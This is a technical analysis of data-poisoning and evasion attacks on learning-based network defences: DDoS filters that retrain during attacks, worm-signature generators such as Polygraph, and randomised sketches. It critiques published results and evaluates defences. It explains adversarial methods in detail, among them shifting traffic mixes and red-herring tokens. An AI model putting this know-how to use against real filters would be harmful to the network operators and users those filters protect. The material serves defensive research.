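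| Type of request | Normal days, $P_n$ | First minute of attack, $P_d$ | $P_n/P_d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing | 0.70 | 0.140 | 5.0 |
| Searching | 0.28 | 0.856 | 0.33 |
| Odd | 0.02 | 0.004 | 5.0 |

Odd requests now score as highly as browsing. Both became rarer by the same factor when the searches flooded in, so dividing by $P_d$ cancels the difference in how common they are on normal days. In the second minute, the filter drops all the searches, which now come from real users, and chooses at random among the rest. It serves about 31 of the 200 real users, while random dropping would serve 40. Using N alone would serve 196, because the odd requests would be dropped first.

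Tann and Chang's evidence partly fits this account. In their plots of the filters' scores for the shifting CAIDA attack, N alone clearly separated attack traffic from normal traffic. With D added, both received similar scores. They attribute this to the generated requests closely resembling normal ones, but if that were the main reason, N alone should also have had trouble separating the two.

An outdated D can't be the whole explanation either, because N-over-D did no better overall when it trained on all the attack data at once. Part of the problem may be how the networks estimate probabilities. D starts from N's embedding and has a similar design, so both may give low probabilities to the same unusual sequences, and dividing would then cancel a difference N had found. Tann and Chang did not test this. Their plots show that adding D removed useful information, but not how much of the loss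 occurred because the attacker changed the mix.

### How early mistakes become labels

The iterative classifier is also weak because it chooses some of its own training labels. Suppose it has learned to associate long requests with attacks, and the attacker switches to short ones. The next update starts from the old classifier and trains it on the new traffic, with every request labelled malicious. If this round doesn't fully correct the old rule, the classifier will still rank real users' long requests among the most hostile. It then trains on those requests as attacks, while the loss treats the attacker's lower-ranked short requests as legitimate.

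Normal-day traffic limits the damage because its labels stay fixed. Its long requests keep training the classifier to accept long requests. But they don't train it to recognize the new short requests as hostile, and if short requests are also common on normal days, those make the damage worse by adding more examples of legitimate short requests.

This account follows from the way the filter works, but the evidence for it is indirect. Tann and Chang analysed N-over-D's scores in detail but did not count how many of the iterative classifier's self-assigned labels were wrong. Some all-data versions of the iterative classifier, which had data from the whole attack, also performed badly, so mistakes carried from one minute to the next can't explain every failure.

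### How realistic the test was

The recordings were already old when Tann and Chang used them. CICIDS2017 simulates the behaviour of 25 users, and its two floods last 17 and 20 minutes. The CAIDA recording captures a real attack of about an hour, but CAIDA removed as much non-attack traffic as it could before publishing it. Tann and colleagues used the 22 minutes before the attack as their normal traffic, so N learned from whatever CAIDA had left in. Errors on "legitimate" requests in the CAIDA data are therefore weak evidence about how real visitors would fare.

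The CAIDA attack is old, but it is not unrealistically small. It reached about 80 megabits per second. Cloudflare (2026), a company that protects websites from such floods, says in its report on the first half of 2026 that 100 megabits per second is enough to overwhelm a server. It also found that about 97% of the network-layer attacks it stopped stayed below 500 megabits per second. Network-layer attacks flood the connection with packets, while Tann and colleagues' filters mainly target application-layer attacks, which send web requests.

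A real attacker would also have to guess the filter's update interval from outside. As with the 2005 filter, the attack would be weaker if the attacker changed the mix much more slowly or much faster than the filter updates.

It's also uncertain whether the generated requests would work as real ones. Tann and Chang acknowledge that they cared less about making the traffic realistic than about misleading the filters, and they do not report sending it to a live server. One of the ten features the filters use describes the server's response to a request, which an attacker can influence but not choose freely.

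### Attack lengths in 2025 and 2026

Many attacks are too short for this kind of poisoning. Cloudflare (2026) found that 96% of network-layer attacks in the third quarter of 2026 ended in under ten minutes, up from about 91% in the first half of the year. Some record-breaking attacks lasted 35 seconds. A filter that collects traffic for one minute and trains during the next would still be using its pre-attack rule when a 35-second attack ended. During a ten-minute attack, it could install about eight learned rules.

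Attacks on the application layer tend to last longer. Cloudflare reports that in the third quarter of 2025, 71% of them ended in under ten minutes, compared with 89% of network-layer attacks. The other 29% lasted long enough for a minute-by-minute filter to learn from the traffic, correctly or incorrectly.

Very long attacks make up a small share of all attacks but are still numerous. IT Masters Mag's *Ataques DDoS de +1 Tbps se multiplicaron por seis*, which draws on Cloudflare's data, reports that 0.387% of attacks lasted more than three hours in the first quarter of 2026 and 0.828% in the second. If the second figure is a share of that quarter's 13.17 million network-layer attacks, roughly 109,000 attacks lasted that long. In the third quarter, the longest sustained attack that Cloudflare linked to Mirai, a family of malware that takes over internet-connected devices, lasted 49.7 hours.

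These percentages also depend on what counts as one attack. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* (2026) counts one 18-day campaign in early 2025 as about 13.5 million attacks, or 39% of the year's network-layer total. The campaign combined several kinds of flood. Each burst alone might be too short to poison a filter, but a filter that kept learning across bursts would have had 18 days of hostile data.

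### Changing traffic is not proof of poisoning

There is good evidence that attackers vary their traffic. In the third quarter of 2025, an attack that reached 29.7 terabits per second randomised various packet attributes. Cloudflare describes this as an attempt to evade defences and says its systems blocked the attack automatically. The randomisation might also have affected a filter that was learning at the time, but Cloudflare's description doesn't establish that it did.

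There is less evidence of planned changes during an attack. Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks hit record scale as 1 Tbps+ campaigns become more common* (2026) credits Cloudflare with finding that attackers combine web-request floods with network-layer attacks and switch methods during an incident. Cloudflare's own report on that half-year mentions that attackers sometimes mix layers, but gives no figures for switching within an attack. The large shifts it measures are between quarters. For example, attacks using CLDAP, a directory protocol that lets attackers bounce enlarged replies off other people's servers, rose by 580% between the first and second quarters of 2026 and then fell by 99.5% in the third. A filter would need to adapt to changes like these, but they are weak evidence of what an attacker does from one minute to the next.

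A filter can also fail because traffic changes, even when no one is trying to mislead it. Heseding (2025), in *Machine Learning-Guided Aggregate Filtering to Counteract Volumetric DDoS Attacks*, points out that when the sources and volume of traffic change, outdated monitoring data can cause a filter to let attackers through or remove legitimate traffic. An operator who sees a filter fail after an attack changes might be seeing ordinary drift, evasion or poisoning.

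The question matters in practice because commercial defences do learn from traffic. Alongside *Hyper-volumetric DDoS attacks skyrocket*, Cloudflare describes a protection system that learns each customer's traffic patterns and keeps adapting to them. An operator would need to compare such a system with a frozen copy, as described earlier, to find out whether learning from an attack had harmed it. Showing that the attacker intended the harm would take further evidence, such as changes in the attack timed to the filter's updates.

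## Whether the poisoned filters did worse than random dropping

Tann and Chang say that shifting traffic sometimes makes online filters perform "much worse than a random filtering strategy". Some of their results support this, but the false rejection rates of around 60% that they point to do not. At the 80% rejection rate they used, random dropping would wrongly reject about 80% of legitimate traffic.

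The figures below come from the January 2022 preprint. Tann and Chang later published a conference paper with a similar title, *Poisoning Online Learning Filters by Shifting on the Move* (2023), and its figures may differ.

### Combined errors at 80% rejection

The preprint calls R the false-positive rate. It also gives recall, the share of attack requests that the filter drops, so A is 1 − recall. It does not give combined errors, so those in the table are A + R, with the corrections explained below. Random dropping would have a combined error of 1.

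| Generated attack | N alone, frozen | N-over-D, one-minute updates | N-over-D, trained on all data | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HULK, imitating normal traffic | 0.32 | 0.78 | 1.04 | 1.26 |
| LOIC, imitating normal traffic | 0.29 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| CAIDA, imitating normal traffic | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.25 |
| HULK, imitating an attack | 0.32 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 1.26 |
| LOIC, imitating an attack | 0.30 | 0.98 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
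| CAIDA, imitating an attack | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 1.25 |

Five of the published values of R, the share of legitimate requests that the filter dropped, needed correcting. The main results give an R of 0.6461 for N-over-D trained on all the data for the first HULK attack, which is the same as the accuracy printed beside it. A separate HULK comparison gives 0.8337, which agrees with the other figures. In four CAIDA results, the number printed as R is actually 1 − precision, the share of dropped requests that were legitimate. The true R can be calculated from the other figures, which imply that 82% of the CAIDA test traffic was hostile and that the filter dropped 80% of all traffic. For example, a printed rate of 0.03 for N-over-D becomes about 0.14.

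With one-minute updates, N-over-D was never clearly worse than random dropping at an 80% rejection rate. Random dropping would have served 20% of legitimate requests. N-over-D served 37% on the HULK attack that imitated normal traffic and 19.75% on the corresponding CAIDA attack, where the difference from random dropping is too small to matter.

The clear failures occurred when N-over-D trained on all the data. On LOIC, it dropped 97% of legitimate requests, close to the worst possible result. As noted earlier, an outdated rule can't explain this version's failures.

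The two CAIDA attacks also show that shifting the mix isn't enough by itself. Both attackers switched among the same three mixes, but the updating filter's combined error was 1.00 against one and 0.19 against the other. The attackers differed in which recording the generator was trained to imitate. Tann and Chang describe the error rates under the two kinds of attacker as similar, but that isn't true here.

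### A column from a different setting

The preprint also lists a false-negative rate, which by its own definition should equal 1 − recall. For the updating N-over-D on HULK, that would be 0.15, but the reported value is 0.90. A filter that drops 80% of this traffic can't let through 90% of the attacks. Out of 1,000 requests, about 770 are attacks and 200 get through, so the filter lets through at most about 26% of the attacks.

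The column makes sense if the filter accepts 80% of traffic instead of dropping 80%. Tann and Chang plot false acceptances against the share of traffic accepted, and false rejections against the share rejected. Reading both plots at 0.8 would therefore give the false acceptance rate for a filter that accepts 80% of traffic and the false rejection rate for a filter that rejects 80%.

This is an inference, but the numbers fit it well. If a filter accepts 80% of the CAIDA traffic, it must let through at least 75.5% of attacks. The column gives 75.6% for N alone on the attack that imitated normal traffic, as expected from a filter that ranked this traffic almost perfectly. All 18 values for N and N-over-D are possible at 80% acceptance, and none implies that the filter would lose more legitimate requests when dropping 20% of traffic than when dropping 80%.

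If the inference is right, some of the updating filters did much worse than random dropping, but at a rejection rate of 20%, where random dropping would let through 80% of attacks. Against the attackers that imitated normal traffic, N-over-D let through 90% on HULK, 89% on LOIC and 76% on CAIDA, with combined errors of about 1.43, 1.44 and 0.80.

Together, the two settings show roughly where N-over-D ranked the HULK traffic:

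| Position in the filter's ranking | Share of all attack requests | Share of all legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Most suspicious 20% of traffic | 10% | 53% |
| Middle 60% | 75% | 10% |
| Least suspicious 20% | 15% | 37% |

The filter ranked about half of the legitimate requests among the most suspicious traffic, and most of the rest among the least suspicious. R is therefore between 53% and 63% for any rejection rate between 20% and 80%. The filter does worse than random dropping at rejection rates from 20% to 53% and better at rates from 63% to 80%, so the two are equal somewhere between 53% and 63%. At the 50% rejection rate of the earlier study, this filter would have done worse than random dropping.

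Tann and Chang suggest accepting a smaller share of traffic to stop more attack requests. On this HULK attack, dropping 80% of traffic instead of 20% would have stopped another 75% of attack requests but also dropped another 10% of legitimate ones. On CAIDA, the same change would have raised the share of legitimate requests lost from about 3% to 80%. An operator who knows only the false acceptance rate can't tell which case applies.

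It isn't clear why N-over-D would rank so many legitimate requests as highly suspicious. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that small errors build up over a sequence. Tann and Chang divided the traffic into sequences of 16 steps, and the filter multiplies their probabilities. If D overestimates each step by 10% relative to N, the score ratio for the whole sequence falls by a factor of 4.6. In a flood that is 80% attacks, perfect estimates would give a ratio of 5 for legitimate traffic that the attacker doesn't imitate, so this error would cancel almost all of that traffic's advantage.

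### Unreliable figures for the iterative classifier

We can't tell from the iterative classifier's results whether it did worse than random dropping, because four of its twelve main results are impossible. Accuracy is a weighted average of the share of attacks dropped and the share of legitimate requests accepted, so it must lie between the two, but in these four results it doesn't. On the LOIC attack that imitated normal traffic, for example, the updating classifier reportedly dropped 55% of attacks and accepted 80% of legitimate requests, with an accuracy of only 21%. The other three impossible results are for the all-data version on the same attack and for both versions on the corresponding CAIDA attack.

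The HULK results are possible in themselves, but they imply that attacks made up between 80% and 91% of the test traffic, while the results for N and N-over-D imply 77%.

Some of the remaining results make sense only if the rejection rate was not 80%. On the CAIDA attack that imitated another attack, the updating classifier dropped 98% of hostile requests and 99.8% of legitimate ones. Its combined error of 1.02 was slightly worse than random dropping, but the larger problem was that it dropped almost everything. Its accuracy was still 80% because most of the traffic was hostile. The all-data version dropped only about 15% of the same traffic. These figures may come from the classifier's own yes-or-no predictions, with no quota applied, which would also explain the varying rejection rates in the earlier study.

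### Why the frozen model did so well

N alone, which learned only from traffic before the attack, had the lowest combined error in all six tests, even counting the doubtful results for the iterative classifier. On the CAIDA attack that imitated normal traffic, N alone lost less than 1% of legitimate requests, so the damage to N-over-D came from adding D.

But N did much worse on the original recordings, with combined errors between 0.70 and 1.35. Differences in how much traffic N rejected can't explain this. On the original LOIC attack, Tann and colleagues found that N caught 35% of attacks and lost 70% of legitimate requests. On the generated LOIC attack that imitated normal traffic, it caught 94% and lost 24%. If N had dropped less of the original traffic, so that it lost only 24% of legitimate requests, it would have caught at most 35% of attacks. The mix of attacks and legitimate requests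 can't explain the difference either, because each rate is calculated within only one group.

N therefore recognised the generated attacks much more easily than the recorded ones, which is odd because the generated traffic was designed to resemble normal requests. Changing the mix may have contributed by making the traffic less normal. In the CAIDA recording, 81% of requests had the same length. One of the attacker's three mixes started 90% of visits with one of the rarer lengths, and most later requests in those visits also had rarer lengths. A model of normal traffic should score such visits as unusual, however realistic each request looks. N may also have processed the traffic differently, since the earlier study used sequences of up to 200 steps instead of 16.

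These tests probably make a frozen filter look safer than it would be against a real attacker, who might imitate normal traffic better. Updating the filter reduced the combined error from 1.35 to 0.12 on the original LOIC attack, but raised it from 0.29 to 0.82 on the generated attack that imitated normal traffic. Always updating or never updating would therefore be the worse choice against one of these attacks.

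Tann and Chang also suggest accepting only requests that closely resemble normal traffic during an attack. They already tested a simple version of this idea with N, and the results suggest it works well against their generated attacks. But N's failure on the original LOIC attack shows that hostile traffic can score as more normal than real users' requests.

### Random update intervals

Tann and Chang tested a defence that varies the time between the filter's updates. The first interval lasts five minutes, and each later one lasts between one and three minutes, chosen at random. An attacker who doesn't know the schedule can't time changes to match it.

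They report that this greatly improved the iterative classifier. The table gives the published percentages before and after the change.

| Generated attack | False-negative rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HULK, imitating normal traffic | 68 → 26 | 57 → 45 | 84 → 68 | 93 → 67 |
| LOIC, imitating normal traffic | 88 → 75 | 20 → 76 | 21 → 37 | 55 → 36 |
| CAIDA, imitating normal traffic | 94 → 10 | 11 → 3 | 88 → 94 | 98 → 93 |
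| HULK, imitating an attack | 100 → 72 | 68 → 47 | 65 → 49 | 68 → 44 |
| LOIC, imitating an attack | 100 → 72 | 84 → 57 | 83 → 53 | 100 → 52 |
| CAIDA, imitating an attack | 3 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 80 → 33 | 98 → 19 |

The error and accuracy columns can't all describe the same filter at the same setting on the same traffic. In three of the six tests, both error columns fell and so did accuracy, but if a filter makes fewer errors of both kinds on the same traffic, its accuracy has to rise. Four of the six accuracy figures for the new version also lie outside the possible range. The error columns seem to support the claim, since both fell in four tests, but accuracy also fell in four tests and recall fell in all six. In the last test both error columns rose, although the increase in the false-positive rate is too small to show in rounded figures.

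The CAIDA attack that imitated normal traffic gave the most favourable result. Accuracy rose and the loss of legitimate requests fell, although the filter caught slightly fewer attacks. This single result is weak evidence for a defence, particularly because the "before" figures for that test are impossible.

The figures for N-over-D are more reliable, and random intervals did not help. On the attacks that imitated normal traffic, the combined error rose from 0.78 to 0.84 for HULK and from 0.82 to 1.01 for LOIC. When the attacker imitated another attack, it rose from 0.80 to 0.86 and from 0.98 to 1.03. It stayed at about 1.00 and 0.19 on the two CAIDA attacks. The preprint's drop in R from 80% to 19% on one of these is another case of 1 − precision printed as R, as every other figure is unchanged to four decimal places.

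Even a real improvement wouldn't show that randomness had helped, because the new intervals were also longer. Suppose the attacker still picks one of its three mixes every minute. A one-minute window then has a 33% chance of containing the next minute's mix, a two-minute window 56%, and a three-minute window 70%. A filter with a fixed two-minute interval would get much of this benefit without randomness. Tann and colleagues also found that longer intervals helped the iterative classifier even when the attack didn't change. A test that separates the two effects would compare random intervals with fixed ones of the same average length, against an attacker who tries to follow the filter's schedule.

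### Choosing among filters prepared in advance

A filter can also respond to a changing attack by switching between rules it learned beforehand. *Defending Root DNS Servers Against DDoS Using Layered Defenses* describes one such system, DDiDD. One of its filters blocks query names that have suddenly become common. The others block unfamiliar senders, senders whose packets seem to have taken the wrong route, and senders who have become much more active than usual.

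During an attack, DDiDD estimates how much traffic each filter would remove. It also has an estimate, from traffic before the attack, of how many legitimate queries each filter would lose. If any single filter can reduce the load enough, DDiDD chooses the one with the lowest expected loss. Otherwise it combines several. It repeats this throughout the attack, for example every second.

The attacker can therefore influence which filter the system uses, but has less influence over the rules inside most filters. The query-name filter is an exception because it learns from current queries. An attacker could flood the server with queries for a popular name to make the filter block that name. But because the name was popular before the attack, the filter would have a high expected loss, and DDiDD would select another filter if one could handle the load.

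DDiDD did much better than random dropping. The test replayed ten real attacks from six years of traffic at one root server, with separate results for each affected site. DDiDD kept the load at an acceptable level at least 93% of the time and lost at most 1.7% of legitimate queries. Traffic rose more than tenfold during the attacks, and the acceptable load was 2.5 times normal, so random dropping would have lost at least 75% of legitimate queries. No single filter worked against every attack, but DDiDD chose a suitable filter or combination within three seconds.

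The system also coped with an artificial attack that used five methods in turn over about 1,000 seconds. It lost 0.7% of legitimate queries and took one to four seconds to choose new filters. That delay mattered little because each method lasted long enough, but an attacker who switched every few seconds might keep the system using the wrong filter.

This isn't a direct test against MimicShift. Many of the recorded attacks had obvious signatures, such as repeated query names or malformed packets, and the replayed traffic didn't react to the defence. None of the five methods in the artificial attack involved poisoning the filters beforehand.

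DDiDD's estimate of legitimate losses could still be useful for other filters. An operator of N-over-D could set aside some trusted data from normal days, apply the current cut-off to it, and count how many requests the filter would drop. This estimates R without labels for the attack traffic. If the filter would drop 97% of these requests while dropping 80% of live traffic, it is doing worse than random dropping. The check would have caught N's failure on the original LOIC attack and N-over-D's on the generated one. It depends on real users behaving much as they did before the attack, so a sudden rush of legitimate visitors could make it inaccurate.

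DDiDD's published rule doesn't compare filters with random dropping. It picks the least harmful filter that can reduce the load, even if that filter drops nearly every legitimate query. Adding random dropping to the options would limit how harmful the chosen filter could be.

### What it takes to do worse than random

A filter that has lost all useful information, such as N-over-D on CAIDA with its combined error of 1.00, does no worse than random dropping. To do worse, a filter has to rank legitimate requests as more suspicious than attacks, at least in part of its ranking. On the generated LOIC attack that imitated normal traffic, the all-data version's ranking was almost completely reversed in this way. If the false-negative column does describe 80% acceptance, the filter ranked about 93% of legitimate requests among the most suspicious 20% of traffic.

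Because its quota is fixed, N-over-D drops the lowest-scoring 80% of traffic even if the scores are almost meaningless. An operator without a quota could drop less traffic when the scores seem unreliable.

A poisoned filter does worse than random dropping only if the cut-off also falls where the reversed part of the ranking matters. For the updating N-over-D on HULK, the rejection rate has to be below some point between 53% and 63%. The attacker has some control over this rate, because the size of the flood affects how much traffic the server has to drop. If the ranking within each group stayed the same, the filter would do worse than random in a smaller flood that required it to drop 40% of traffic, but not in one that required it to drop 80%.

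None of these conditions requires the attacker to change its traffic or the filter to learn from that traffic. N alone met all three on the original LOIC attack.

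## Worm signature generators and the errors a learner can be forced to make

A computer worm spreads by copying itself from each infected machine to others with the same software flaw. A filter can stop it by blocking traffic that matches a signature, a pattern that every copy contains. In the early 2000s, researchers built systems that generate signatures automatically, because people could not write them fast enough to keep up with an outbreak.

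A worm has to include particular bytes to exploit a flaw, so the correct rule stays the same throughout the outbreak. This gives signature generators an advantage over flood filters, since a flood can consist of almost any kind of request. The attacker tries to make the generator's search for the rule take as long as possible.

### From suspicious traffic to a signature

An initial classifier sorts recorded network traffic into two pools, a suspicious pool of likely worms and an innocuous pool of everything else. This classifier may be accurate but too slow to check all traffic. For example, it might run the vulnerable program under close monitoring to see whether a message takes control of it. The signature generator uses the two pools to learn a faster rule. It looks for tokens, which are short strings of bytes, that are common in the suspicious pool and rare in the innocuous one, and the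 filter blocks new traffic that contains them.

Polymorphic worms make this harder by scrambling most of their code differently in each copy. *Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2005) combines several short tokens in one signature, since the few bytes that exploit the flaw have to stay the same. The simplest version of the system, the conjunction learner, keeps every token that appears in all the suspicious samples and blocks only messages that contain all of these tokens.

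### Red herrings in correctly labelled worms

Newsome, Karp and Song then attacked their own system in *Paragraph* (2006). Their attacker adds tokens to worm samples that the worm doesn't need to function. Every sample in the suspicious pool is still a correctly labelled worm, so better labelling would not help.

In one version of the attack, every early copy of the worm contains the same 400 unnecessary tokens, so the signature requires all of them. The attacker then leaves out one token, and new copies get past the filter. When the generator receives one of these copies, it drops that token from the signature, and the attacker leaves out another. The filter misses every worm until the generator has collected 400 samples. Like the erratic attacker who misled the 2005 packet filter, this attacker stops sending whatever the filter has just learned, but eventually runs out of tokens.

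A simpler version needs no timing. Each copy includes each of α unnecessary tokens with probability p. After s samples, about αpˢ of these tokens have appeared in every sample by chance, and the signature requires them all. The expected share of worms that the filter misses is

$$A = 1 - p^{\,\alpha p^{s}}.$$

With 400 unnecessary tokens, p = 0.995 and 100 samples, about 242 remain in the signature and the filter misses 70% of worms. Newsome and colleagues tested the formula by adding tokens to a real exploit for a web server, and the measured rates matched it.

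They also simulated an outbreak among a million vulnerable machines, with 1,000 monitored addresses collecting samples. An ordinary polymorphic worm infected 4,990 machines, about 0.5%, before the generator had the five samples they assumed it needed. Random red herrings raised this to 305,000, and dropping them one at a time raised it to 330,000.

The size of this effect depends on how rarely the worm hits a monitored address. Between one sample and the next, the worm infects about 0.1% of the remaining vulnerable machines. After 400 samples, the infected share is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. Ten times as many monitored addresses would reduce that share to about 4%, unless the attacker added more tokens. But the simulation assumes that every new signature reaches every filter instantly. If each update took a minute, 400 updates would take more than six and a half hours.

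Hamsa, a later generator, resisted these attacks better. It stops adding tokens once the signature causes few enough false alarms on the innocuous pool, so it doesn't pick up hundreds of unnecessary tokens. Hamsa missed 5% of worms under the random attack that made Polygraph miss 70%. Newsome and colleagues thought an attacker could still mislead Hamsa by getting fake samples into the suspicious pool.

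None of these red herrings makes a filter worse than random dropping. A signature that requires hundreds of extra tokens hardly ever matches a legitimate message, so R is close to 0. Even when the filter misses every worm and A is 1, the combined error is about 1, the same as with no filter.

### When legitimate messages score higher than the worm

Polygraph also has a naive Bayes learner, which scores a message by how much more common its tokens are in the suspicious pool than in the innocuous one. It multiplies these ratios as if the tokens occurred independently, and blocks messages whose score exceeds a threshold. Red herrings don't work against it, because they only raise the worm's score, while the threshold depends on the scores of innocuous messages.

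An attacker can instead raise the scores of some innocuous messages. Suppose that ten tokens appear in 5% of legitimate messages, always together, and that each copy of the worm includes three of the ten at random. Each token is then in 30% of worms and 5% of legitimate messages, a ratio of 6. A legitimate message with all ten tokens scores 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, even though tokens that always occur together should count as only one piece of evidence. A worm scores 6³ = 216 for its three tokens, multiplied by a factor for its essential bytes. If those bytes occur by chance in one legitimate message in 100,000, the factor is 100,000 and the worm's total is about 22 million. The filter therefore can't block the worm without also blocking that 5% of legitimate messages.

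If the operator accepts those false alarms, the combined error is only 0.05, but anyone whose messages always contain the ten tokens loses service completely. If the operator doesn't accept them, the filter misses every worm and the combined error is about 1. A threshold between the two scores would block the legitimate messages and still miss the worm, for a combined error of 1.05, though Polygraph's method of choosing a threshold would normally avoid that result. Collecting more samples doesn't help in any of these cases, because the ratios stay the same.

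Newsome and colleagues calculated when this attack works and found that the attacker has considerable room for error in choosing tokens. The attack becomes easier if the attacker can add traffic to either pool. Polygraph takes its innocuous traffic from an old recording to keep out samples of a new worm, but a patient attacker could plant the misleading tokens before knowing which flaw the worm will exploit.

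### How many mistakes an attacker can force

Hamsa had better results, but Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) proved in *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries* that, under fairly general assumptions, no signature generator can avoid the problem altogether.

In this model, the true signature consists of n essential tokens, all of which appear in every worm. For each essential token, the attacker can find decoys that the generator can't distinguish from the real one. Each position has r candidates, including the real token, so there are rⁿ possible signatures. The generator can use any learning algorithm. It classifies one message at a time, learns the correct answer and updates before the next message arrives. The attacker knows which algorithm and features it uses, but can't corrupt the labels.

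Suppose there are two essential tokens, the first either "aaaa" or "cccc" and the second either "bbbb" or "dddd". The attacker sends a message that contains every candidate token except "cccc". The message is a worm if the first essential token is "aaaa" and harmless if it is "cccc", so either decision by the filter is wrong for two of the four possible signatures. A message that lacks only "dddd" then divides the remaining two signatures in the same way. In the worst case, the filter makes two mistakes before it knows the signature.

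With more candidates, each mistake may still rule out only half of them, so a learner can be forced to make at least n log₂ r mistakes. The table gives Venkataraman and colleagues' results and an example with four essential tokens and 16 candidates for each.

| Filter | Mistakes an attacker can force | With n = 4, r = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | n log₂ r | 16 |
| Randomised | ½ n log₂ r on average | 8 |
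| Allowed no false alarms | n(r − 1) missed worms | 60 |
| Allowed no missed worms | rⁿ − 1 false alarms | 65,535 |

A filter that may never raise a false alarm can block a message only if it would be a worm under every signature still possible. The attacker can therefore leave out one decoy at a time, and each missed worm rules out only that decoy. Polygraph's conjunction learner follows this rule, so it needs 400 samples to eliminate 400 unnecessary tokens. Allowing some false alarms lets the filter test possible signatures sooner. If it must raise fewer than two false alarms, the attacker can still force at least 30 missed worms in the example, but with no limit on either kind of error, the minimum falls to 16.

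A filter that may never miss a worm can be forced to make many more errors. It has to block any message that could be a worm under even one remaining signature, and a harmless message may rule out only that signature. But the attacker sends these harmless messages, so blocking them harms real users only if their own traffic contains the same combinations of tokens. The 65,535 false alarms therefore don't determine R.

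The numbers are also counts of learning rounds, and many copies of the worm may get through in each round. In the simulated outbreak, about 0.1% of the remaining machines were infected per round, so 16 missed rounds would infect about 1.6% of machines and 60 would infect about 6%. A good algorithm can keep the damage near the lower end. Winnow, which the paper cites, makes at most about n(log r + log n) mistakes.

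The guaranteed minimum number of mistakes is lower when worms look very different from normal traffic. In the example, suppose that legitimate messages never contain more than two of the four essential tokens. For a deterministic filter that adds up weighted tokens and only has to classify worms and ordinary traffic correctly, the minimum then falls from 16 mistakes to 4. If legitimate messages can contain three of the tokens, it is about 10. Venkataraman and colleagues concluded that signature generators may work for worms that look very different from normal traffic, provided that few or no samples are mislabeled.

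All these totals are finite because every mistake rules out some possibilities and the true signature, unlike a flood filter's target, never changes. The generator must also retain what it has learned, so Newsome and colleagues assumed that Polygraph would keep all its old samples. Otherwise, an attacker could stop it from ever finding the true signature.

### Wrong in every round

If the true answers follow no fixed rule, an adversary can make a deterministic predictor wrong every time by working out its next prediction and making the opposite true. Shalev-Shwartz (2011), in *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization*, credits this result to Thomas Cover.

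Take a filter that predicts whichever outcome has been more common so far, and predicts an attack when there is a tie:

| Round | Filter's prediction | True outcome | Filter's total errors | Coin flip's expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attack | Legitimate | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Legitimate | Attack | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Attack | Legitimate | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | Legitimate | Attack | 4 | 2 |

The filter drops both legitimate requests and accepts both attacks, so its combined error is 2, the highest possible value. A coin flip has a combined error of 1 on average. A more sophisticated rule would do no better, because the argument depends only on the adversary being able to predict the rule's output.

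The adversary in this argument has far more power than most attackers. In rounds 1 and 3, it has to produce a legitimate request exactly when the filter is about to drop one. Real attackers choose their own traffic but rarely control what legitimate users send. They can look for traffic that the filter will accept, which raises A. To raise R as well, they have to teach the filter to reject something that legitimate users were going to send anyway. The argument proves that no deterministic filter is safe against every sequence of requests, but it gives no estimate of how often a real filter will do worse than random dropping.

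### Low regret on false labels

A filter can escape the forced errors by making its decisions partly random, as long as the adversary has to choose the outcome before seeing the current coin flip. The adversary may know the filter's method and all its earlier coin flips. Shalev-Shwartz gives a guarantee for this setting in terms of regret, the number of extra errors a learner makes compared with the best fixed rule in hindsight. For T rounds and N candidate rules, some randomised algorithm has an expected regret of at most

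$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,T\ln N}.$$

With 10,000 requests and two rules, "always accept" and "always drop", the regret is at most about 59 errors. One of the two rules must be right at least half the time, so the filter makes at most about 5,059 errors on average, hardly more than the 5,000 expected from a coin flip. With 1,000 candidate rules, the regret is at most about 186 errors.

This guarantee is useful only if the labels are true. The iterative classifier's initial labels mark all attack-period traffic as hostile, so under these labels the best fixed rule during an attack is to drop everything. A filter that did so would have no errors and no regret under these labels, but it would block all legitimate users during the attack.

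A few false labels do limited harm. If F labels are false, the learner may make up to F more true errors than were counted, and the best rule may make up to F fewer. The regret on the true labels can therefore exceed the measured regret by at most 2F. With 100 false labels among 10,000, the bound on regret rises from 59 errors to 259. With 4,000 false labels it rises to 8,059, and the guarantee is practically worthless.

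Low regret doesn't ensure good service, even with correct labels. Regret counts all errors equally, as accuracy does, so it can favour dropping everything in a large flood. It also compares rules on the requests that actually arrived, although an attacker might have sent different requests against a different rule.

### What hidden randomness protects

Random choices protect a filter only while the attacker can't see or infer them. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) examines this problem in sketches, which are small randomised summaries of data too large to store. A network monitor might use one to detect when a few sources are sending most of the traffic.

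One classic sketch gives every source a random plus or minus sign, adds up all the packets with those signs, and squares the total. Averaged over the random signs, the result is the sum of the squares of the sources' packet counts. Suppose two sources send 1,000 packets each, so the correct answer is 2 million. The sketch gives 4 million if their signs match and 0 if they differ. These errors average out when the traffic is unrelated to the signs. But if the monitor's reactions reveal which sources have opposite signs, an attacker can split a flood evenly between them and add nothing to the total. Practical versions combine many such totals to reduce random error, but an attacker who adapts to the outputs can still mislead them.

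Random samples have the same weakness. Woodruff and Zhou describe an adversary who watches a sample as it forms and chooses later data so that the sample always ends up with the smallest or largest values. Training on a random sample of traffic is therefore safer if the attacker can't find out what the sample contains. Random update intervals also lose their value if the attacker can quickly detect each update from the server's replies.

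Good defences exist when data is only added, as in a running count of packets. An estimate that only needs to be right to within a factor of two can change rarely, which limits what an attacker can learn, because each change can leak information. Another defence hides the algorithm's random choices using differential privacy, a mathematical way to limit how much outputs reveal about hidden data. When data can also be deleted, the most common kind of sketch needs far more memory to withstand an adaptive attacker. If the attacker can see the algorithm's internal state, some estimates require almost as much memory as storing the data. Cryptography can help with others if the attacker's computing power is limited.

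These defences keep a summary accurate for the traffic that arrived. If an attacker sent most of that traffic, the summary mostly describes the attacker's traffic, and a filter that treats that summary as normal will still learn the wrong rule.

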